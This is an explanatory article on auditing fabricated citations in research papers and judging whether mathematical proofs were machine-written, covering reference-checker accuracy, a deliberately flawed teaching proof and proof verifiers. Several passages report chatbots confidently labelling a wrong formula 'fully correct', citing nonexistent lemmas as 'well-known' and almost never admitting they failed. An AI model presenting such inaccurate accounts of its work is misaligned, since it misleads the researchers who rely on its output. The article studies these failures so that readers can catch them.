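*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports a much higher rate for the same conference. Roughly one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers had at least two references that were probably fabricated, and the rate was similar at USENIX Security, a computer security conference. The paper's fairly strict definition of fabrication covers nonexistent works and substantially wrong author lists, but excludes a wrong year or conference and small differences in names.

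One in twenty would be about 265 NeurIPS papers, roughly five times as many as on GPTZero's list, even though GPTZero needed only one fabricated reference to include a paper. One likely reason for the gap is that GPTZero published only part of what it found. Its page mentions hundreds of fabricated references but lists only 100 confirmed ones that nobody had reported before. Different definitions can't explain the gap, because GPTZero also counts altered author lists. Russinovich and colleagues count probable cases, and some may be false alarms, since *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) found that the Russinovich team's program also flags many sound references. The true rate is therefore probably between the two figures.

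| Audit | Material | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | 2.5 million biomedical papers, 2023 to early 2026 | References with a PubMed identifier whose titles no database had | 1 paper in 2,828 (2023), 1 in 277 (early 2026) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million papers and preprints, 2020–2025 | Unmatched titles above the level before ChatGPT | 0.21–1.91% of references (August 2025) |
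| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 computational linguistics papers | Papers with at least one fabrication confirmed by hand | 0.28% (2024), 2.59% (2025) |
| Shmatko and colleagues | 4,841 NeurIPS 2025 papers | Papers with at least one published, confirmed fabrication | About 1.1% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 papers | Papers with at least two probable fabrications | About 5% |

Some results are shares of references and others are shares of papers, so the two kinds are not comparable. ArXiv papers in Zhao and colleagues' data have about 30 references each. If 0.39% of references were fabricated and spread at random, about 11% of papers would contain at least one. The real share is lower if fabricated references tend to cluster in the same papers, as they did in İlter's surveys, where two papers contained 11 of the 13 fabricated references.

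The rate of fabricated references also varies by field and date. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found fabricated references in 2.3% of the papers at one 2026 conference, close to Sakai and colleagues' figure for 2025. İlter originally reported that 17% of references in the survey papers could not be found, but traced nearly all of these failures to faulty software and corrected the fabrication rate to 0.14%.

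### Reference errors before ChatGPT

Reference errors were common before chatbots. CIDRAP reports that reviews cited by Topaz's team found an error of some kind in about one in four references in medical journals. References to nonexistent works were much rarer.

Bienz and colleagues compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four conferences on high-performance computing. They looked for references whose titles did not appear at the place cited, either because someone had reworded a real title or because the work did not exist. They found none in 2021 and 38 in 2025, spread across 13 of 353 papers. References with mostly wrong authors also rose from none to 46, a count that includes references to works that did not exist. Misspelled names, swapped first and last names, and missing or extra authors were common throughout.

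Before ChatGPT's release, human authors occasionally cited works that nobody can find. *GhostCite* describes a 2022 paper from that period that cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as a 2021 conference paper, but the proceedings contain no such paper. The citing authors may have expected the conference to accept the manuscript.

The Lancet audit gives a rough upper limit for biomedicine before ChatGPT, probably no more than a few fabricated references per 10,000 papers. It found about 4 per 10,000 in 2023, when many of the papers being published had been written before chatbots were widely used. But 9% of the audit's flags were wrong, and if those errors were spread evenly over the whole period, they would account for about 1.5 of the 4.

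A wrong year is a typical error in human-written references. Tay notes that it usually comes from faulty source data, for example when Google Scholar merges two versions of a paper. GPTZero likewise treats spelling mistakes, dead links and missing page numbers as plausibly human. Someone copying a reference can easily mistype a name or leave something out.

Other faults are hard to produce by copying. GPTZero's examples include guessing a first name from an initial, adding authors who don't exist, and rewording a title while keeping its meaning. A person with the paper open has no reason to do any of these, although someone citing from memory might reword a title. A language model writes the reference from scratch, so it can easily replace a phrase or name with another that is about as likely.

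Authors who never used AI can also pick up a fabricated reference by copying it. Sakai and colleagues found that Google Scholar lists a non-existent 2024 paper on bypassing chatbots' safety rules, and that more than one published paper cites it. They also traced a wrong arXiv number for a real paper through hundreds of later citations. An author who copies such a reference has failed to check the original, but may have written the paper without a chatbot.

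Ansari suggests that models can also pass on copied errors. One fabricated reference on the NeurIPS list appears in an earlier preprint, and Ansari infers that a model learned it from there. But the preprint and the NeurIPS paper that cites the reference have very similar titles and both present a method called NFL-BA, so they look like two versions of the same paper. The reference may instead be left over from an early draft.

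### Whether a false reference invalidates a paper

The NeurIPS board responded to GPTZero's list by saying that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, "the content of the papers themselves are not necessarily invalidated" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). The board gave the example of authors who give a model a partial description of a work and ask it for the formatted reference.

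At least one case on the list, from the paper *AutoSciDACT*, may fit this description. The paper's authors told GPTZero that the reference had gone wrong when it was generated, and supplied the one they had meant, a real paper with the same first author but a different title and arXiv number.

In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2026) rejects the board's reasoning. She argues that authors cite earlier work to support their claims, so conferences should treat an invented reference like an invented experimental result, even if it was an accident. She accepts that accidents happen. When a friend of hers asked a model only to fix the formatting of a correct reference list, the model added a non-existent paper that listed the friend and some well-known researchers as authors. But in her view, machine-learning researchers know that models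 make such errors, so failing to check for them shows that getting the facts right was not a priority.

The board and Jessica are partly answering different questions. Jessica concedes that the proofs or experiments in such papers may be correct, as the board says. She mainly objects that the authors didn't check their work, which she thinks conferences should not tolerate. Sakai and colleagues are closer to the board, arguing that a few bad references usually warrant a correction because reviewers accepted the papers for their main contributions.

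How much a false reference matters depends on what it supports. If a proof relies on a theorem from a paper that does not exist, the proof has a gap. Review articles consist largely of claims about other work, and in the Lancet audit, they had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers. The number of false references also matters. One paper on GPTZero's list has 13, and most match no real title or author. A formatting accident is unlikely to explain that many, and a reader could reasonably doubt that the authors had read the work they claimed to build on.

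Readers can test this by removing the false reference and any claim that rests only on it, then checking whether the paper's conclusions still follow. They will often have to do this themselves, because journals rarely act. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged were still uncorrected.

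## How reference checkers work and when they are wrong

The large audits used software because 111 million references are too many to look up by hand. Editors can run similar programs, called reference checkers, on a single manuscript. A checker extracts each reference, searches for it in databases of publications and flags any it cannot match. A flagged work may not exist, but the software may also have misread the reference, or the databases may not include the work.

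### One reference, step by step

*GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions* (Esau, Shmatko and colleagues) describes a paper submitted to ICLR 2026 that cited a real 2025 preprint, "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", with a link to arXiv. The reference named five authors, none of whom wrote the preprint.

The checker first has to split the reference into authors, title, venue, year and identifier. This is hard with a PDF, which records where characters sit on the page but usually not which of them form the title. In *Is This the Real Life?*, Stringhini and Blackburn (2026) describe a checker called Hallucinator, which they built and used while chairing two computer science conferences. They found existing PDF software unreliable and wrote their own rules for 20 reference styles. Hallucinator still made mistakes when a line break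 split a word or a journal's name ran into the title. In the example, the arXiv link contains a stray space, so a program that stops reading at the space would lose the identifier.

Some checkers can instead read the bibliography file that the authors used to produce the PDF, which avoids most of these problems. Publishers' databases are less dependable. *Testing Our Foundations* examined 828 references whose listed authors seemed not to match the records of ACM, a computing society that publishes journals and proceedings. In 229 cases, the printed reference was correct and the error was in ACM's stored copy of it.

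Next, the checker looks up the identifier and compares the title registered for it with the cited title. Real references can fail this step because ACM displays some numbers that look like DOIs but were never registered, and because authors sometimes rename a preprint after others have cited it. The example passes because its link leads to a preprint with exactly the cited title. A checker that stopped here would accept the reference despite its invented authors.

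If the identifier is missing or fails, the checker searches for the title. No database covers everything, and many lack theses, technical reports and older papers. The system that screened submissions for ICLR (2026) also flagged real papers whose titles the citing authors had translated into English. Databases limit how many searches a program can make, too. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that gives a reference zero points both when its only database refuses the search and when the search finds nothing.

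Searching several databases helps only if the checker combines the results sensibly. In *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), language models could make up to five lookups per reference, but they tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found no match. For Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, this raised the false positive rate about 3.4-fold, to 43%. The paper recommends flagging a reference as missing only if none of the databases has it.

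Titles in references rarely match database records letter for letter, so checkers measure similarity and apply a threshold. Neralla and colleagues' checker scores the title, authors and journal from 0 to 100 and combines them:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

A score of 80 or more counts as "verified", 60 to 79 as "partial" and anything lower as "likely hallucinated". If the software cannot extract the authors or the journal, it uses the title's score instead. The example has a perfect title match, no correct authors and no journal, so it would score 60 + 0 + 15 = 75, or "partial". If the software had failed to read the author list, the same reference would have scored 100 and counted as "verified".

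Neralla and colleagues tested the checker on 100 fabricated NeurIPS references collected by GPTZero. It rated 66 as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial and six as verified. Titles scored 62 on average and author names only 8, so author names were a much better clue, although the formula gives them less than half as much weight as titles. The test included no real references, so it does not show how often the checker wrongly flags them.

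Comparing author lists also causes false alarms. People often cite the GPT-4 and DeepSeek reports under the company's name instead of the individual authors' names, and some database records list no authors. Human writers also leave names out. *Testing Our Foundations* found 225 references with faulty author lists, and missing names were by far the most common fault.

Finally, a person has to check the flagged references. Stringhini and Blackburn ran Hallucinator on 50 NeurIPS papers in which GPTZero had already found fabrications. Hallucinator flagged 172 of 2,649 references, and the researchers confirmed 107 as fabricated, including 36 that GPTZero had not listed. Even in these papers, the other 65 flags (38%) were false alarms. Misread PDFs caused 32 of them, errors in comparing author names caused 23, and gaps in the databases caused 10.

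### How 17% became 0.14%

İlter's audit of 50 survey papers about language models shows how badly a checker can mislead. Version 1, posted in January 2026, reported that 17.0% of the citations (939 of 5,514) could not be resolved to any work. A reader then asked how this figure fitted with the paper's own breakdown, which put 78.5% of the failures down to parsing errors. In November, İlter replaced the paper with a version that withdrew the result and identified four errors:

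- The rule for recognising DOIs did not stop where the DOI ended. When the software lost the space after a DOI, it attached the following text and looked up an identifier that did not exist. Of the 154 citations that version 1 classed as broken links, 116 had extra text attached and another 33 were cut short.
- The software extracted no citations at all from 16 of the 50 papers. These papers held a third of all the references.
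- The archived data do not reproduce the statistics that version 1 gave for individual papers.
- Version 1 gave the study period as 16 months, but the papers spanned only four and a half. It had used a flat trend over the supposed 16 months to argue that the problem had reached a stable level.

The first two errors distorted the count, and the others undermined the conclusions drawn from it. When İlter traced the 939 failures, 652 were real works that the new program confirmed automatically. Another 208 matched no reference in the papers and were probably pieces of tables, captions and broken lines. None of the remaining 79 was fabricated either. Version 1 had therefore caught no fabricated references. İlter later found 13, nine of them in papers from which version 1 had extracted nothing.

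For version 2, İlter read 9,281 references from the source files of all 50 papers. Excluding websites, software and uncheckable entries left 9,012. The program confirmed 8,645 of these and found that another 41 were real works with faulty identifiers. İlter reviewed the remaining 326 by hand and judged 13 to be fabricated, or 0.14% of the 9,012.

Even in this more careful audit, failing to find a work was weak evidence that it was fabricated. A second round of searching found no match for 138 references, but only seven of them were fabricated. At least 56 were real papers, and 57 were items such as blog posts, reports and theses.

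A correct identifier can make a chimeric reference look correct, as it did with the distorted reference to the Self-Refine paper. Another chimeric reference had the correct arXiv number for CodeMixBench, a real preprint by Sheokand and Sawant, but added two authors, changed the title and named a conference. Looking up the number shows only that it belongs to a real paper, not that the rest of the reference is right.

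Comparing titles helps, but a chimeric title often resembles the real one. İlter's program measured similarity by how many letters would have to change to turn one title into the other. It accepted matches of at least 85% and classed those between 50% and 85% as partial. Eight of the 13 fabrications were among the 277 partial matches, where a hurried reader might take them for minor discrepancies. Automatic author comparison singled out only two of the nine chimeric references. For five of the others, the altered title no longer led to the real paper, so there was no author list to compare.

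The 0.14% figure is probably too low, because the program accepted any reference whose title matched and compared authors only when the title didn't match. It would have accepted the ICLR example, which has the right title and link but invented authors. İlter also prepared the verdicts with an AI assistant's help, and no second person checked them independently.

### Five checkers tested on 104 references

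Badalova and Mayr tested five checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had checked each reference manually and classed 33 as problematic and 71 as good. All five programs compare references with several databases, but they handle failures differently. Russinovich's *RefChecker* describes a program that also has a language model search the web, then compares the reference with any likelier source before deciding whether it is fabricated. Russinovich and colleagues report that it cost about four cents per paper in one large scan.

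The table gives each program's results. The last column shows what each program's precision would be if only 0.39% of references were bad, which is Zhao and colleagues' estimate of the share of references on arXiv that are fabricated.

| Checker | Caught (of 33) | Wrongly flagged (of 71) | Recall | False positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 0.39% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 97% | 51% | 47% | 0.7% |
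| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 94% | 48% | 48% | 0.8% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 88% | 39% | 51% | 0.9% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 73% | 75% | 31% | 0.4% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 55% | 28% | 47% | 0.8% |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference but wrongly flagged half of the good ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed nearly half of the problematic references. HalRef flagged good references slightly more often than problematic ones, so its flags were no better than chance in this test.

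The precision figures from the test look tolerable only because nearly a third of the references were problematic. If its rates in the test held, RefChecker would catch about 38 of the 39 fabrications in a set of 10,000 references, but it would also wrongly flag about 5,050 references, so only one flag in 134 would be right. In a typical paper with 30 references, an editor would have to check about 15 good ones that it had flagged.

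This may be too pessimistic. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problematic references came from one document. Besides fabricated references, the test counted those with wrong venues, faulty DOIs or the wrong publication status as problematic. A program that warns about such details will raise many flags that don't suggest fabrication. When Russinovich and colleagues used RefChecker to audit conference papers, it usually judged under 1% of references to be probably fabricated, so it cannot have been calling half of the real ones fabricated. The test may have counted its milder warnings as flags.

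Kim and colleagues ran a larger test, with 2,526 references and 14 types of error, on 12 language models without database access and a simple DOI lookup. The DOI lookup had the lowest false positive rate, 4%, but caught only 22% of the faulty references. The language models' false positive rates went as high as 70%. The models also tended to flag papers published after their training ended. GPT-5.1's false positive rate rose from 41% to 76% on a set of recent papers.

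The best results in that test came from a two-stage design. A program with fixed rules checked every reference, and a language model investigated only the uncertain ones. One version caught 99% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the good ones. These rates are a best case because the team developed the program alongside the test. Even at these rates, if 0.39% of references were fabricated, about nine in ten flags would be wrong.

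A stricter program can raise far fewer false alarms, but it will miss more fabricated references. The Lancet audit, which checked only references with a DOI or PubMed identifier, had a precision of 91%, according to CIDRAP. That implies about 360 false alarms among 97 million references, or roughly four per million.

### Screening the submissions to ICLR 2026

Esau and colleagues first scanned 300 ICLR 2026 submissions with a reference checker. The software flagged 90, and people confirmed that 50 of those contained at least one fabricated reference. Esau and colleagues say that the software catches 99 of 100 flawed references, and that its false positive rate is higher than its miss rate because it flags anything it cannot verify online.

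GPTZero then screened more than 700,000 citations in ICLR submissions and flagged 9,000 for manual checks, according to *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026). Because it flagged only 1.3% of the citations, its false positive rate cannot have been much above 1.3%, far below the rates in Badalova and Mayr's test. The flags were concentrated in about 1,000 manuscripts, but if the sample of 300 had been typical, over 3,000 of the conference's 19,525 submissions would have contained a fabricated reference. Either the sample was unrepresentative or the full screening was more cautious.

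ICLR still describes the false positive rate as significant. The area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of groups of papers, checked the flagged references first, and the programme chairs then checked them all again, so at least three people examined each flagged paper. The conference rejected every paper with a confirmed fabrication and let authors appeal. It has not published how many papers it rejected for this reason, but the number is at most 779, the total it rejected without full review for violations of any kind. ACL also had people confirm each flag before it rejected papers.

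### Checking a flagged reference by hand

Some cases remain unclear even after a manual check. Naddaf and Quill used a company's checker to pick out the 100 most suspicious of about 4,000 publications. They confirmed that 65 had a reference to a work that did not seem to exist and cleared 22. The other 13 remained uncertain, in some cases because they cited regional journals in other languages.

A chatbot with web search can help look for cited works. In *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, Ali and Elawady (2026) planted ten non-existent works among 100 references. Claude flagged all ten and Gemini flagged nine, missing one whose title resembled a real paper's. Ali and Elawady still recommend that a person review every flag.

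The following procedure draws on the checks in *Testing Our Foundations*, İlter's re-audit, and Naddaf and Quill's article. A failed lookup, such as a search that times out or a database that rejects the query, does not count as evidence for or against a reference.

1. Read the reference in the paper itself, since the checker may have misread it.
2. Follow the DOI or link. If it leads to a work, compare the title and all the authors. If it leads to the wrong work or to none, note the faulty identifier and continue, because the cited work may still exist.
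3. Search for the title in at least two databases and on the web. Try it without the subtitle and, if the authors may have translated it, in the original language. Repeat any search that failed to run. A bare entry in Google Scholar is not enough, because it also lists some works that do not exist.
4. Look in the journal volume or proceedings that the reference names. This can show that a detail is false. *Testing Our Foundations* describes a reference to pages 36–42 of a 2020 proceedings, in which no paper starts on page 36.
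5. Search for a real work that the reference may have distorted, using the name of a method or a distinctive phrase from the title. If one turns up, compare every detail.
6. Class the reference as correct, real but with errors, fabricated or unresolved. *Testing Our Foundations* counted a reference as fabricated only if a second person also failed to find the work and the entry contained something demonstrably false. Of 464 suspicious references, 30 met that standard. If a work cannot be found but nothing in the reference is demonstrably false, class it as unresolved and ask the authors for a copy.

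## Misused notation and faulty mathematical argument

Anyone can look up a reference, but only a reader who follows the argument can tell whether a proof works. A proof can go wrong in its notation or in its reasoning. A *notation fault* is a symbol that the author never defines, gives a new meaning without notice, or uses against its own definition. Faults of reasoning are usually more serious, because they can leave the theorem unproved. Readers who suspect that a language model wrote a proof point to faults of both kinds:

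| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Undefined symbol | A theorem says that an error is smaller than Cλ, but the paper never explains λ |
| One symbol with two meanings | σ is a standard deviation on page 3 and a permutation on page 5 |
| Mismatched dimensions or types | An equation adds a list of three numbers to a list of four |
| Hypothesis never used | A theorem concerns continuous functions, but its proof never uses continuity |
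| Lemma that does not exist | A proof relies on "Lemma 4.7", but section 4 has only five lemmas |
| Uneven detail | The author spends half a page expanding (x + y)², then writes that the main result "clearly" follows |

An unused hypothesis may be harmless, since some theorems are true under weaker conditions than stated. But if the theorem is false without the hypothesis, the proof must contain an error, because the same argument would prove the false version.

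*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes Danus, a team of AI agents that proves theorems and writes papers about them. Liu, one of its developers, says that the system's papers are hard to read quickly because it compresses steps too much and uses unconventional notation.

### A flawed proof, line by line

The proof below has all six faults. It is about perfect squares, which are whole numbers multiplied by themselves, such as 36 = 6 × 6.

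*Claim.* Let a and b be positive whole numbers with no common factor greater than 1. If ab is a perfect square, then a and b are both perfect squares.

*Proof.*

1. Since ab is a perfect square, ab = n² for some positive whole number n.
2. By the definition of a square, n² = n × n. Multiplication is commutative, so ba = n × n as well.
3. Let p₁, …, pₙ be the different primes that divide ab. Let eᵢ be the number of times that pᵢ divides a, and fᵢ the number of times that it divides b.
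4. Every prime divides a perfect square an even number of times, so eᵢ + fᵢ is even.
5. By a well-known parity lemma, eᵢ and fᵢ are therefore both even.
6. Let q = (e₁/2, …, eₙ/2). Then a = q², and similarly b = r².

Lines 1 and 4 are fine. Line 2 is true but useless. An author in a hurry probably wouldn't write it, but a student might, to look thorough, and a model might too. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies which found that AI-generated proofs are verbose and tend to dwell on local details.

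In line 3, n gets a second meaning. If a = 4 and b = 9, then n is 6 in line 1 but 2 in line 3, because 36 has two distinct prime factors, 2 and 3. A hurried human could easily make this mistake, since mathematicians use n for almost any whole number, and it is even easier for two co-authors who each wrote half of the proof. A model could also make it, so the mistake is very weak evidence of who wrote the text.

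Line 5 is the only difficult step, and the proof justifies it with a lemma that does not exist and could not be true, because 1 and 3 are both odd but their sum is even. The step also needs the hypothesis that a and b have no common factor, which the proof does not use here. Without it the claim is false, since 2 × 8 = 16 is a perfect square but neither 2 nor 8 is. A person who understood the theorem would probably remember this condition. However, a tired author might misremember a lemma, and each of two co-authors might assume that the other had checked it. Line 5 is therefore better evidence that a model wrote the proof than any other line, but it is not strong evidence.

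In line 6, q stands for a list of numbers, so it cannot be the square root of a, and r is undefined. The author presumably meant q to be the product of the primes, each raised to half its exponent. Mathematicians often use this sort of shorthand in their own notes, and someone may have cut the definition of r while shortening the text.

The theorem is true, and its faulty proof needs only one substantive correction. Since a and b share no prime factor, each pᵢ divides only one of them, so one of eᵢ and fᵢ is zero and the other equals their sum, which is even.

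### Mistakes in proofs by language models

In *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models make serious mathematical mistakes. They gave 77 research-level problems to models with access to web search and mathematical software. The mathematician who wrote each problem graded the proofs from 0 to 3, without knowing which model had produced them, and recorded the kinds of error.

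In the current version of the benchmark, which includes models from 2026, graders found fundamental misunderstandings of mathematical concepts in 10% of solutions. Logical errors, such as unfounded assumptions, were more common, and Claude Opus 4.6 made them in 42% of its answers. The best model, GPT-5.4, solved an estimated 49% of the problems completely.

Schmitt and colleagues say that a professional mathematician in the relevant area would be unlikely to have some of these misconceptions. If so, finding one in a specialist's paper would be good evidence that the specialist neither wrote nor properly read that passage. The benchmark can't show how strong this evidence is, because the graders saw no human solutions and so could not measure a false positive rate. Graders of the same answer also gave exactly the same score only 56% of the time, and their agreement on particular errors and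 achievements ranged from 67% to 94%.

The mistakes were often hard to see. A typical wrong solution contained a single false claim or simplifying assumption, stated confidently and sometimes called a "well-known result", like line 5 of the flawed proof. Different models' solutions sometimes used the same wrong shortcut, so a second chatbot's approval may add little evidence that a proof is correct. Almost none of the answers included a statement that the model had failed to find a proof, even on open problems.

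One bad step can invalidate a proof, so even a low error rate makes a long proof unreliable, as Kontorovich (2025) shows in *The Shape of Math To Come*. If a proof has 1,000 steps and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that the whole proof is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. A reader who sampled ten steps would probably find nothing wrong. The calculation assumes that nobody checks the steps along the way, but newer systems do check them.

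*The AI Research Assistant* (Bui-Thanh, 2026) describes using Claude and ChatGPT to study a method of estimating integrals from a function's values and derivatives at two endpoints. The project needed a general formula for integrating by parts n times. One chatbot produced a formula labeled "fully correct" that lacked the factorials in some of its terms. The error is hard to spot because the formula can still be right in the simplest case, where 1! = 1, and goes wrong in the next, where 2! = 2.

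Later, Bui-Thanh wanted to prove that half of a set of equations was redundant, which would follow if certain weights at the two endpoints mirrored each other. The chatbot's first proof assumed that they did. When Bui-Thanh objected, it gave a second proof that assumed a related function was symmetric, which is not true in general. It found a correct proof only after Bui-Thanh suggested combining two earlier formulas.

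Bui-Thanh calls the worst of these errors "plausible nonsense" and lists some warning signs:

- a result that seems too neat for the difficulty of the problem;
- a long explanation that is vague at the critical point;
- inconsistent answers to similar problems;
- missing intermediate steps;
- numerical tests that contradict the theory;
- reliance on "well-known" facts that nobody has verified.

These examples come from one person's experience with two chatbots, and people make the same errors. Bui-Thanh's students had also proposed a wrong version of the integration formula, and a chatbot noticed the mistake. Bui-Thanh caught the chatbots' mistakes before publication, whereas a reader of a finished paper sees only the mistakes that its author missed.

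### Whether AI proofs have a style

Even a correct proof may show signs that an AI wrote it. Li and colleagues asked three models to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, using only Euclid's starting assumptions and the propositions already proved. Claude Opus 4.6 did this three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. The team compared the definitions, assumptions and earlier results cited in each proof with those cited in Thomas Heath's English edition.

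The measure was Jaccard similarity, the number of items both proofs cite divided by the number at least one cites. If one proof cites A, B and C and another cites B, C and D, they share two items out of four, so their similarity is 0.5. The three runs of Opus had an average similarity of about 0.68 with one another but 0.37 with the human proofs. About 40% of the AI citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% of the human ones. The AI proofs were longer, averaging 375 to 702 words depending on the model, compared with 314 in Heath's text.

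Li and colleagues conclude that AI tends to build arguments from first principles instead of citing established theorems. The pattern held for all three models and under different prompts. However, the comparison uses only one human text, and two human mathematicians might differ just as much. The instructions may also explain part of the difference, because the models had to list everything they used, while many of Euclid's definitions go uncited in the original proofs. Citation habits differ in modern research papers, so an editor could not apply the 40% figure to a manuscript.

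The study also suggests that errors are becoming rarer. Experts confirmed seven to ten faulty proofs in each of the three Opus runs, or about 2%, and no proposition had a faulty proof in all three. An AI judge found no faulty proofs from Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, though the experts did not review those two runs.

Sometimes an AI proof is essentially the same as a human one. *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) describes a test by Ronnie Cheng, who had finished a combinatorics paper but not yet released it. Cheng gave the problem to the AI system Danus, which had no access to the paper. According to Cheng and two colleagues, Danus wrote a proof equivalent to the one in the paper, so nobody could have used the argument's structure to tell whether a human or an AI wrote it.

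None of these studies measured errors in notation. Li and colleagues compared citations, and IMProofBench's error categories cover logic, calculation, invented facts and misunderstood concepts, but not symbols. Without counts of notation errors in machine-written and human-written papers on similar subjects, we can't estimate a likelihood ratio for an undefined symbol, and any claim that it is typical of AI is based on anecdote.

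### Fewer faults that a reader can see

The likelihood ratio of notation faults is probably falling. Danus was in use in July 2026, but by September its developers had replaced it with Pharos, which Liu says has a better writing process. One agent writes an outline, each section then has its own writer and checker, and another agent checks the whole paper. Separate writers could easily use the same symbol for different things, as human co-authors do, but the final check may catch such clashes.

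Suppose that notation faults, such as undefined symbols, once appeared in 30% of AI-written papers and 15% of human-written ones (invented figures). A fault would then have had a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of AI authorship. If better models reduce the AI rate to 5% while the human rate stays the same, the ratio falls to one third, and a fault becomes weak evidence that a person wrote the paper.

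Three of OpenAI's 722 recent AI-written mathematics manuscripts were withdrawn because of a single sign error, Retraction Watch reported. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised fourteen more manuscripts within days, according to Liu. Humans have long made sign errors too. Before these manuscripts existed, Kontorovich warned that in analytic number theory a single misplaced minus sign deep in a long argument can invalidate the main result.

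Those 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but the true share with errors is higher, because about half of the manuscripts had not been verified when OpenAI released them. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, checked eleven of the manuscripts with a program called OSVerify and found mistakes in every one. Liu, a co-author of that study, reports that OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, that experts confirmed them, and that the manuscripts' main conclusions still held after revision. The eleven dealt with prominent problems, so they may not be typical of the rest. Mistakes are also not unique to AI. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, searched published papers for mistakes and found them there too.

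OSVerify works in two stages because models are better at confirming an error than at finding one. In the first stage, a model repeatedly splits the proof into smaller parts and looks for errors in each part, with the full text available for context. This produces many false alarms. In the second stage, a model classifies each suspected error separately as a false alarm, a minor error or a substantial error. OSVerify rejects a proof if this stage confirms at least one substantial error.

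Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify on solutions to research-level problems, deliberately using a fairly weak model. With a false positive rate of at most 5%, OSVerify caught 58% of the invalid proofs, while a vote among repeated verdicts from the same model caught 36%. Extra training of the second stage raised OSVerify's rate to 62%. If one proof in ten were invalid, a program that caught 58% of the invalid proofs and wrongly rejected 5% of the valid ones would be right in about 56% of its rejections, so an expert would still have to check each rejection.

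The errors that remain can be very hard to find. Liu and two colleagues used AI to help prove the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks by recent Claude and GPT models found no error in an early draft, but OSVerify then found one that affected three places. A journal editor reading for misused symbols would have had little chance of noticing it.

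### What a Lean proof certifies

Some mathematicians have a computer check proofs instead of relying on human readers. Lean, the most popular program for this among mathematicians, is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. It checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and previously proved results. Mathlib, a large shared library, supplies many of those results.

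Lean would reject the flawed proof about perfect squares. It would report r as an unknown name and give a type error where the proof uses the list q as a number. It would also reject line 5, since no library contains a proof of a false lemma. Line 2 is pointless but would pass, because Lean checks validity, not style.

A Lean proof certifies only the theorem as stated in Lean, which may differ from the one in the paper. For example, an author might mistranslate a claim as "if a, b and ab are perfect squares, then a is a perfect square", which is trivial to prove in Lean because the conclusion is among the assumptions. Someone who understands both versions has to check that they match.

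Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, reports that around 45% of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, and that the three withdrawn papers did not. On the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a passage from the post saying that the code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main result. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything.

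Xena also recommends testing AI-generated Lean code before trusting it, and says that nobody had yet done this systematically for the OpenAI papers. Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept an invalid proof. Still, if the code passes those tests and its theorem matches the paper's, it is far stronger evidence of correctness than any reader's impression of the prose.

A reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis illustrates the two checks separately. Hadari and Koberda (2026) recount in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* that Levent Alpöge announced the proof, found with Claude, on November 20, 2026, and released about seventeen million lines of Lean code. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified that the code proved the standard statement of the hypothesis.

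Lean code doesn't show who wrote the paper that comes with it. Taylor (2026), in the guide *Lean for the working mathematician*, says that recent AI has made it possible for mathematicians in general to check their own papers in Lean. A person may therefore write every word of a paper and leave the Lean code to a model. OpenAI, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, describes a different division of work for ten results it announced in August 2026. The model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then translated them into Lean. The code would look much the same if people had written the manuscripts without the model.

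### Older rules for spotting wrong proofs

Mathematicians had ways of recognising wrong proofs long before language models. In 2008, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published ten signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong. One is that the authors didn't use TeX, the standard software for typesetting mathematics. Others are that the paper gives a lot of space to standard material, that it goes straight into technicalities without offering a new idea, and that its methods seem too weak for the problem.

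The sign about TeX no longer works on anyone who uses a chatbot. Bui-Thanh found that the chatbots produced well-formatted mathematical documents, so a person who has never read a research paper can now submit something that looks like one. Kontorovich argues that readers also judge an unfamiliar author partly by the quality of the exposition and the handling of unusual cases, but that they cannot use these cues to separate good papers from bad ones when one AI system writes them all.

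The signs that concern the argument have remained more useful. Aaronson distrusts weak methods much as Bui-Thanh distrusts results that are too neat, and both lists warn against papers that give too much space to the wrong parts. Aaronson also warns against an approach that seems to prove something much stronger than the authors claim, and perhaps something false. This test exposes the error in line 5 of the flawed proof, because the same reasoning would also show that 2 and 8 are perfect squares.

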